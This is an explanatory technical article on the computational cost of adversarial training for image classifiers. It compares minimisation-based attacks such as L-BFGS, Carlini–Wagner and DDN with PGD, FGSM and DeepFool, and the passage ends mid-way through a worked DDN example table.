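# Adversarial training with minimisation-based attacks: why it is slow on large datasets, and the faster approximations

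## What adversarial training computes and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training generates these examples against the model as it learns, and trains it on them. This takes a lot of computation, because making one good adversarial example means solving a small optimisation problem, and training on a large dataset means solving that problem many times for every input.

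*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a dog that the image classifier Inception v3 labels "curly-coated retriever". After a small change to the pixels, the classifier labels it "microwave". The change has an L2 norm, or Euclidean length, of 0.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or about 268,000 values in all. Spread evenly over them, a change of length 0.7 moves each value by about 0.0014, roughly a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The other common measure of size, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale lets every value move by up to 8 levels.

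### Two forms of the search

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, δ for the change, and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that alters the output:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to: the model's label for x + δ is not y

A fixed-budget attack starts from a set size ε and looks for the most damaging change within it:

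maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Both problems also keep every pixel value in its valid range. Each has a matching measure of robustness, either the average smallest distance to an error or the average worst loss within a budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists both measures as common.

Rony and colleagues explain that the fixed-budget problem is easier because its constraint involves only δ. An optimiser can take any step and then project the result, which means moving it to the nearest permitted point. Projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε under the L∞ norm, and shrinks δ to length ε under the L2 norm if δ is longer. Neither operation needs a pass through the model. The minimum-distance constraint, by contrast, depends on the model's prediction. No simple formula gives the nearest input that a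 neural network mislabels, so the optimiser can't enforce this constraint by projection.

Attackers usually get round this with a penalty method, which drops the constraint and minimises ‖δ‖ + C × (a term that falls as the model moves towards a wrong label). An attack that runs a numerical optimiser on such a sum is called a minimisation-based attack; the first, from 2013, used the L-BFGS optimiser. If the constant C is too small, the model still classifies the changed input correctly, and if it is too large, the change is larger than necessary. When Rony and colleagues ran a penalty attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values than ordinary ones, so a constant that suits a model early in training may not suit it later. In practice the attacker searches for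 C separately for each input and runs a fresh optimisation for each value tried.

### The training objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed the fixed-budget search inside training. Their objective is:

minimise over θ: the average over all pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximisation in brackets is the inner problem. Training alternates between searching for a damaging change to each input in a small batch, with the weights fixed, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update when the search solves the inner problem exactly, because a step that lowers the loss on the changed inputs then also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss functions have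 kinks and the search finds only approximate solutions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For each input value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. Π projects the result back into the budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the researchers set ε to 8 levels and took seven steps of 2 levels each. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the case with a single step of size ε.

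PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. They also saw no benefit in several restarts per training step, since each image gets a new random start the next time it appears.

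### Counting gradient evaluations

The natural unit of cost is the gradient evaluation, which consists of one forward pass through the model to compute the loss for one input and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that a gradient with respect to the input takes about as much computation as one with respect to the weights, so the same unit can be used for both.

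Ordinary training on N examples needs one gradient evaluation per example in each epoch, or full pass over the data. Over E epochs that makes N × E. An attack of K steps adds K evaluations per example before the weight update can happen. If the attack also has to try S values of a search constant such as C, and runs K steps for each, it adds S × K. The total is

N × E × (1 + S × K)

PGD has no such constant, so S = 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with K = 10 one epoch takes 50,000 × 11 = 550,000 gradient evaluations, against 50,000 for ordinary training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trains for 100 epochs. At that length, PGD training takes 55 million gradient evaluations and ordinary training takes 5 million. A penalty attack that tried nine constants at ten steps each would need 455 million, and ten steps are very few for a penalty attack.

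Measured training time is fairly close to the count. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, a ratio of 6.9 compared with the formula's 8. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) says training with ten-step PGD takes around ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

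Testing a trained model takes much less computation than adversarial training. The weights are fixed, so each input needs only one search. A sample of inputs is enough because the test estimates a proportion, and 1,000 randomly chosen inputs give that proportion to within about three percentage points, however large the dataset. A 100-step attack on 500 images takes 50,000 gradient evaluations, the same as one epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

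This is why an attack can be fast enough for testing but too slow for training. Rony and colleagues found that a well-known minimisation-based attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, took over 35 hours for 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At that rate, one pass over ImageNet's training set of roughly 1.28 million images would take about five years.

Adversarial training needs new examples as the model changes, so a developer cannot store one set and reuse it in every epoch. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) already described its training as continually updating the examples to keep pace with the current model. Figures from Mądry and colleagues suggest why this is necessary. Their robust CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unchanged test images correctly. Seven-step PGD against the model itself cut accuracy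 to 50.0%, but the same attack computed against a copy of the network that had undergone only ordinary training left it at 86.0%. Examples made for other weights had almost no effect, so a model trained on a stored set would soon have little left to learn from it.

### Parallel and sequential limits

The formula multiplies dataset size by step count, but the two behave differently once a developer has many processors. The search for each image is independent of the others, so a hundred machines can each attack their own share of a batch and then pool their gradients for the weight update. A larger dataset therefore mainly requires more hardware.

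Training on more machines usually means larger batches, and so fewer weight updates per epoch. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, found that standard adversarial training on ImageNet lost a good deal of both ordinary and robust accuracy as the batch grew with the number of machines. They countered the loss by setting the learning rate separately for each layer of the network. The machines also have to exchange gradients at every update, which takes time. Compressing the gradients from 32 bits per number to 8 lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 percentage points.

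The steps within one search cannot run in parallel, because each PGD step begins where the previous one ended, and the weight update has to wait for the last step. *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that even with a single attack step and unlimited processors, adversarial training takes at least twice as long as ordinary training. By the same reasoning, ten steps make each update take about eleven times as long. Searches with different values of C can run in parallel if the attacker fixes the values in advance, but if each value depends on the result of the previous search, the searches must run one after another and each update takes longer still.

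Liu and colleagues run the attack and the weight update in parallel. They compute the adversarial examples for the next batch from the current weights while the current update is still running, so the examples are always one update out of date. With enough processors, this is nearly as fast as ordinary training. But their attack has only one step, and they aimed to improve accuracy on unchanged images, so the result is weak evidence about how much robustness slightly outdated examples would preserve.

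### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack of a given size. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack of that size, because a better attack might succeed on inputs where this one fails.

The choice of test attack therefore matters, and the attack used in training is a poor choice. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to it, for example by gradient masking, where the gradients near an input stop pointing towards damaging changes that still exist. PGD follows those gradients, so it fails to find the changes and the model looks robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a severe case, in which a defence's reported robust accuracy of 48.4% fell to 20% when the attack ran for 50 steps and to 10% at 250 steps. Repeating the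 attack three times per image lowered it to 7%, and a different attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original lowered it to zero. The model of Mądry and colleagues was far more robust, though its accuracy also depended on the attack. It scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in its training, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this experience into a standard test, AutoAttack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts as correct only if it survives all of them:

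- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the usual cross-entropy loss
- the same method on a loss that does not change when a model scales its outputs up or down, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- a minimum-distance attack called FAB, also aimed at nine wrong labels
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries

The variety of attacks matters as much as the number of steps. One model in the AutoAttack study kept 89% accuracy under the PGD version with cross-entropy loss and 0% under the version with the other loss. Across 49 models, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Mądry and colleagues' model had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

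Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, so the two PGD variants alone can use 1,000 gradient evaluations on one image. Running both on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes at most 10 million evaluations. Running them in every epoch of a 100-epoch training run would require about 5 billion. A developer can therefore easily find a stronger attack for testing than the one used in training, because the stronger attack would take too much computation to train with.

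AutoAttack is still widely used, often on a sample of the data. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 validation images. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have accuracies under AutoAttack of 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8 levels, and 26% to 64% on ImageNet with a limit of 4.

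## The first minimisation attack and its linear shortcuts, 2013 to 2016

The first minimisation-based attack appeared in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used an optimiser to find small changes that make a network mislabel an image. On MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changes with an average root-mean-square size of only 0.058 made a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. People had expected a network that labels an image correctly to label very similar images correctly too, and tests with random noise seemed to support this. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. On AlexNet, a much larger classifier of ImageNet photographs, the optimiser's changes averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, less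 than two steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

### The penalised cost and the search for c

Szegedy and colleagues first choose a wrong label, l, and look for the nearest image that the model gives that label:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to: the model's label for x + δ is l, and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

They then replace the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l) over δ, subject to: every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

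The loss is computed for the wrong label l, so it falls as the model becomes more confident in l. The limits on pixel values remain hard constraints because the optimiser, a version of L-BFGS that accepts upper and lower bounds on each variable, can enforce them directly.

The constant c multiplies the size of the change, so a higher c makes the change smaller, and the smallest successful change comes from the largest c that still produces the label l. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c, which would be right only if the constant multiplied the loss. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) multiply the loss by the constant instead, so they search for the lowest value that works.

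This method would find the exact smallest change if the loss were a convex function of the image. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation and may depend on the starting point.

### Where the time goes

Tabacof and Valle describe the whole procedure. They start with a very small constant C on the loss and run the optimiser, doubling C and running it again until the model gives the target label. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between a value that fails and one that works, until the gap is smaller than the starting value. Each test of C is a complete optimisation of up to 150 iterations. To save time, each run starts from the change produced by the last successful or attempted run.

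If the first success comes after ten doublings, the halving stage needs eleven more runs, for a total of 21 runs and up to 3,150 iterations per image. In the cost formula N × E × (1 + S × K), S is the 21 runs and K is the maximum of 150 iterations per run. One pass over the 60,000 training images of MNIST could therefore take 189 million gradient evaluations, compared with 60,000 for ordinary training. Starting each run from an earlier solution reduces this number, but it would have to fall by a factor of several hundred to match ten-step PGD.

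One iteration can also take more than one gradient evaluation. L-BFGS chooses a direction and then runs a line search, which tries step lengths until the objective has fallen far enough and the slope along that direction has flattened. In *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* (1989), Liu and Nocedal recommended trying the full step first and keeping it if it meets both conditions. If it doesn't, each further trial needs another pass through the model.

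The number of L-BFGS iterations also varies between images. Some searches finish early and others run to the limit, so a batch takes as long as its slowest image unless the programmer keeps regrouping the unfinished ones. PGD takes the same number of steps for every image, which suits graphics processors because they work fastest when applying one operation to a large batch.

This search is for a single target label. To find the nearest error of any kind, the attacker would have to repeat it for all 999 wrong labels of each ImageNet image. Tabacof and Valle considered that too much computation and picked target labels at random. Their ImageNet experiment used 25 photographs with five target labels each, for a total of 125 adversarial images.

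### What L-BFGS stores

Some surveys give a different reason why the attack is slow. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, attribute it to estimating the Hessian matrix, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes computing the inverse Hessian as part of L-BFGS. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the function being minimised, which describe how the slope in each direction changes as any input value changes. It has one row and one column for every input value. OverFeat, the ImageNet classifier that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes 146,523 input values, so the Hessian has about 21 billion entries, which would fill 86 gigabytes at four bytes each.

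L-BFGS, or "limited-memory" BFGS, never builds this table. Liu and Nocedal state that the matrices "are not formed explicitly". After each step, the algorithm stores how far each variable moved and how much each entry of the gradient changed. This pair of lists gives the curvature along the direction of that step. The algorithm keeps only the most recent pairs and combines them with the current gradient to choose the next direction. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, which for OverFeat comes to 4.4 million numbers, or about 18 megabytes. The arithmetic on these lists takes little computation compared with a pass through a deep network.

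The full BFGS method maintains a matrix of that size. Chen notes in *Lecture 23 L BFGS* that its memory and work per iteration both grow with the square of the number of variables, a problem the limited-memory version solves. In *Algorithm 778*, Zhu, Byrd and colleagues present the limited-memory version with bounds, which the attack uses, as suitable for problems where information about the Hessian is hard to obtain. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) returned to full BFGS in *LP-BFGS attack*, and kept its memory and computation manageable by letting the attack change only a small number of selected pixels.

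The time goes on passes through the model rather than on the Hessian, so a faster attack has to use fewer passes. Changing only how the optimiser handles the Hessian would not solve the problem.

### The pool of stored examples

Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on their adversarial examples, using MNIST and a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Attacking every image again at every epoch would have taken too long, so they kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the ordinary training data, and continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new examples.

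The network's error on unchanged test images fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone, a standard technique that keeps the weights small, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gain over dropout is about ten images, roughly what chance alone could produce. The result is also weak evidence of how hard the trained network was to fool, because it measures only ordinary accuracy.

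Training on adversarial images alone brought no improvement. The researchers saw a gain only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers and used the altered outputs to train the layers above, with a separate pool of examples for each layer. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that this benefit does not extend to networks whose hidden units have no upper limit on their output. Such a network can make its hidden values so large that a change of fixed size no longer matters. Goodfellow's group concluded that it is usually better to change the input.

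A pool saves time because only the replacements need a new search. If the pool holds 60,000 examples, as many as there are training images, and 5% are replaced in each epoch, training needs 3,000 searches per epoch instead of 60,000. At up to 3,150 iterations per search, that is still up to 9.5 million gradient evaluations, more than 150 times as many as in an ordinary epoch. Replacing so few examples also means that the average one is about 20 epochs old.

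Examples from a minimum-distance attack stop fooling a model especially quickly as it trains. The attack stops just past the model's decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary puts the example back on the correct side. Szegedy and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that gives an idea of the effect. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST and attacked the first. The resulting images always fooled the first network, but the second misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with about 2% of unchanged images. When the researchers scaled up the same changes from an average size of 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%. Two separately trained networks differ more than one network does from its own earlier version, so stored examples would lose their effect more slowly than these figures suggest. The figures do show that larger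 changes stay effective for longer, which gives fixed-budget attacks an advantage when a developer wants to reuse examples.

### Cheaper variants in 2014

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, removed the search for c. They used a sample of images to choose one value for each combination of model and dataset, aiming to keep the average change small while fooling the model at least 99% of the time. Each image then needed only one optimisation, which reduces S to 1. Because the shared constant has to work for the most resistant images, it changes the others more than necessary.

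Their Deep Contractive Network is trained without the attack, so there is no inner problem to solve. The training loss instead includes a penalty that grows with the sensitivity of each layer's output to its input. For a fully connected network with two layers of 200 units, the penalty raised the average change needed to make the network fail by 17%, from 0.087 to 0.102. For a convolutional network, the average rose by 12%, from 0.095 to 0.106. The attack still succeeded on every image, and error on unchanged images rose from 1.6% to 2.0% for the fully connected network and from 0.9% to 1.2% for the convolutional one.

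Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in the same month that training on L-BFGS examples had been impractical because of "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop". They added that the amount of computation had made experiments difficult, which was partly why nobody had shown that the method beat dropout on a leading benchmark. They proposed an alternative that needs only one gradient computation.

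### FGSM: one linear step

For a small change δ, the loss is close to a linear function:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input value i. Suppose each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Put together, this is the fast gradient sign method:

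δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Under this approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The sum has one term for each input value, so in an image with many pixels, changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large rise in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this explains why adversarial examples exist. They noted that modern networks consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts, because such networks are easier to train.

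FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a model that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The worst change within the budget depends only on the signs of the weights, so training can use a formula for the worst-case loss instead of a search. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of unchanged images and 99% of images changed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. FGSM is only an approximation for deep networks, but it still worked well against those with ordinary training. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of deep network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the changed MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

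Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version, which they generated using the current weights. One backward pass on the original image can supply the gradients for both the attack and the weight update, so the method needs as few as two gradient evaluations per image, twice as many as ordinary training.

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on unchanged test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The average error over five runs was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training. The 0.782% average was the lowest reported for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, but it was statistically indistinguishable from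 the previous best of 0.79%.

Robustness improved much more, with error on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, the researchers trained networks on random changes of the same maximum size. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when the noise added or subtracted exactly ε at every pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The benefit therefore came from using the gradient to choose the direction of the change.

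The 17.9% figure applies only to the attack used in training. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than to find minimal changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that FGSM has a low success rate, especially against a defender who expects it. They describe the L-BFGS attack as slow but highly successful, and recommend iterative attacks of perhaps 40 steps as a compromise. Single-step training has stayed in use because it needs little compute, although researchers later found that models trained this way can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks.

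### DeepFool: repeated linear steps

DeepFool applies the linear approximation to the minimum-distance problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a classifier with two classes whose answer depends on the sign of a score f(x). If the score is linear, f(x) = w · x + b, then the boundary between the classes is a flat surface, and the shortest route to it has a formula:

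δ = −( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For example, if the score is 2 and the weight vector has length 4, the boundary is 0.5 away.

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the score at the current image, takes the step, and repeats with a new gradient until the label changes. The steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image across.

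With more than two classes, there is a boundary between the current label and each other class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the length of the gradient of that difference. It steps towards the nearest boundary and then estimates all the distances again.

DeepFool doesn't need to search for a constant or do a line search, because its formula gives the length of each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three steps. Each step takes more computation than a step of FGSM because it needs a gradient for every class it considers. The method always moves towards the boundary that appears closest at each step, so it can miss a smaller change elsewhere. FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, also uses repeated linear approximations of the boundary.

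Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the three attacks on one image at a time. The table also gives the average size of the change, measured as the L2 length of the change divided by that of the image. For FGSM, they used the smallest ε that fooled the model on 90% of the images.

| Network and dataset | L-BFGS attack: time, size | DeepFool: time, size | FGSM: time, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | over 4 s, 0.25 | 0.11 s, 0.20 | 0.02 s, 1.0 |
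| Fully connected, MNIST | over 2 s, 0.12 | 0.05 s, 0.11 | 0.01 s, 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | over 50 s, 0.024 | 1.1 s, 0.023 | 0.18 s, 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | over 7 s, 0.039 | 0.22 s, 0.030 | 0.05 s, 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | no figure | 0.51 s, 0.0027 | 0.05 s, 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | no figure | 0.80 s, 0.0019 | 0.08 s, 0.047 |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times are from a mid-2015 MacBook Pro without support for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running such computations on its graphics processors. The ImageNet times are from a GTX 750 Ti, an inexpensive graphics card.

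Attacking each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once on Network in Network would take at least 2.5 million seconds (about 29 days) with L-BFGS, about 15 hours with DeepFool and 2.5 hours with FGSM. Over 100 epochs of training with new examples in each, the attacks alone would take nearly eight years with L-BFGS, 64 days with DeepFool and 10 days with FGSM. Better hardware shortens all of these times, but L-BFGS would still need far more passes through the model than the other two.

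DeepFool was faster than the L-BFGS attack, and its changes to the images were also slightly smaller on all four networks where the researchers ran both. FGSM was four to ten times faster than DeepFool, but its changes were between 3.5 and 25 times as large. Even these two faster methods were slow for training on ImageNet with the experiment's hardware. At their speeds on GoogLeNet, one pass over the 1.28 million training images would take 12 days with DeepFool and 28 hours with FGSM.

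### Fine-tuning on DeepFool and FGSM examples

DeepFool was fast enough for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to try some training with it. After ordinary training, they trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs at half the previous learning rate. One version of each network trained only on DeepFool examples, another only on FGSM examples, and a third on the original images. They used the same training data in all five epochs, which suggests that they computed the examples once, against the network as it was before the extra training. This takes much less computation than full adversarial training.

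They measured robustness as the average size of the change that DeepFool needed to fool the network. Training on DeepFool examples raised it by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network, and much of the gain came in the first epoch. Training on FGSM examples could lower it. The errors on unchanged test images also moved in opposite directions:

| Network and dataset | After original images | After DeepFool examples | After FGSM examples |
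|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The robustness figures are somewhat biased towards DeepFool, because the researchers used it for both training and testing. The test errors do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. To check the effect of measuring with FGSM instead, the researchers fine-tuned Network in Network on FGSM examples again, at a lower learning rate, and measured robustness with both attacks. The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch that DeepFool detected.

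Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought that FGSM's changes did harm because they were too large. This is easy to believe on MNIST, where the average FGSM change for LeNet was as long as the image. A change that large can turn a 1 into something that really looks like a 7, and training the network to call it a 1 then teaches it something false. To test the idea, they multiplied the DeepFool changes by 2 and by 3 before fine-tuning, and the networks became less robust as the changes grew. Since the direction of each change stayed the same, oversized changes must be harmful in this set-up. The reverse test, shrinking FGSM changes to the length of DeepFool's, would have shown whether size also explains why FGSM failed.

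Figures from the two studies suggest that perturbation size only partly explains their different results. In the FGSM examples for LeNet on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel was 0.26 of the largest pixel value, almost the same as the ε of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used. For the fully connected network, it was only 0.11. Yet test error rose to 4.4% on LeNet and 4.9% on the fully connected network, while in the earlier study it had fallen from 0.94% to 0.84%.

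The training procedures were very different, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the original images half the weight in the loss and computed new adversarial examples as the network changed. The fine-tuned networks were trained without original images, probably on a fixed set of adversarial examples. DeepFool examples did well under the same conditions, perhaps because their changes are so small that the network still learns from nearly normal images. Training with larger changes seems to require original images as well, or new examples at every step, as in the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

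## The Carlini–Wagner attack and a version fast enough to train on

DeepFool and FGSM are fast because they replace the optimiser with linear approximations. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner kept the optimiser and made it find smaller changes. Their L2 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled an ImageNet classifier with changes of average length 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. It also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Two years later, Rony and colleagues still considered it the most effective L2 attack. It was far too slow for training, so they designed a faster one.

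### Logits, tanh and Adam

The Carlini–Wagner attack picks a wrong label t and solves:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ) over δ

f(x + δ) = max( highest logit among the other labels − logit of t, 0 )

A logit is the raw score a network gives a label before it converts the scores into probabilities. The function f is positive while another label scores higher than the target label t, and zero once t has the highest score. An attacker who will accept any wrong label instead uses the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong labels.

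Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. The average length of the change was 4.35 with cross-entropy, the loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used, and 3.47 with the logit difference. The logit difference did better because logits change almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example, while probabilities change very little at first and then quickly. For one of the weaker objectives, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is then far too large by the end, and the length of the change has almost no effect on the optimiser's steps.

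The second alteration deals with the limits on pixel values. L-BFGS could enforce them directly, but most optimisers can't. Clipping the pixels after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the value of w. This let them use Adam, a gradient-based optimiser common in neural network training. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave equally small changes but took longer.

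In the comparison of objectives, the researchers tried 20 values of c for each example and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each, a total of 200,000 gradient evaluations per example and target label. One pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 12 billion gradient evaluations, 20,000 times as many as ten-step PGD needs for its attacks. Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but running only 1,000 steps would still take 2,000 times as many gradient evaluations as PGD.

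Carlini and Wagner give two reasons to care about an attack's speed. One is that the attack might be used in the inner loop of adversarial training. The other is that an attacker must be able to run it in practice, and they considered the attacks fast enough for that because none took more than a few minutes per image.

### Why each image needs its own c

A simplified case shows what c depends on. Suppose the correct label leads by m, and the lead shrinks by s for each unit of distance in the steepest direction. The nearest error is then at distance m/s. At a distance d short of the boundary, the cost is d² + c(m − sd), which is lowest at d = cs/2. The search reaches the boundary only if cs/2 is at least m/s, so the smallest constant that works is

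c = 2m / s²

With a lead of 10 and a slope of 20, the nearest error is 0.5 away and c must be at least 0.05. If the slope is only 5, the nearest error is 2 away and c must be at least 0.8, so dividing the slope by four multiplies the minimum c by sixteen. This is consistent with the wide range of best values that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST. It is also consistent with the higher values that adversarially trained models often need, because adversarial training tends to flatten the model's response to small changes.

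In the simplified case, a larger c would do no harm, but on a real network it makes the first steps overshoot. Carlini and Wagner found that their MNIST attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could find with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

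Rony and colleagues tested the attack without the search, using one value of c and one learning rate tuned for each dataset and a single run of up to 100 steps. On ImageNet the average change had length 0.99, against 0.47 for the full attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. On MNIST, the short attack succeeded on only 32% of images when aimed at the hardest target label. Some of this loss comes from having fewer steps rather than from fixing c. Splitting the 100 steps into four searches of 25 steps each raised success on the hardest MNIST labels to 70%, but made the changes nearly twice as long.

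### Decoupled Direction and Norm

The attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty and therefore no c. It keeps a current radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps K times:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image.
2. Rescale the gradient to length α, the step size, and add it to the current change δ.
3. If the model already misclassifies the current image, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it doesn't, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
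4. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, which puts the new image on a sphere of radius ε around the original.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

The attack returns the shortest change that fooled the model. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and lowered α from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Rescaling the gradient in step 2 removes the difficulty with cross-entropy, because only the gradient's direction then matters.

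For a worked example, take an input with two values and a model that errs once the first value has risen by 0.9. The shortest successful change is (0.9, 0). Suppose that the gradient at the original input points in a poor direction, (0.6, 0.8), and that everywhere else it points along (1, 0). With α held at 1, the first four iterations are:

| Iteration | Current input misclassified? | New radius | New change | Result |
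|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.050 | (0.63, 0.84) | correct label |
| 2 | no | 1.103 | (0.98, 0.51) | error |
| 3 | yes | 1.047 | (1.01, 0.26) | error |
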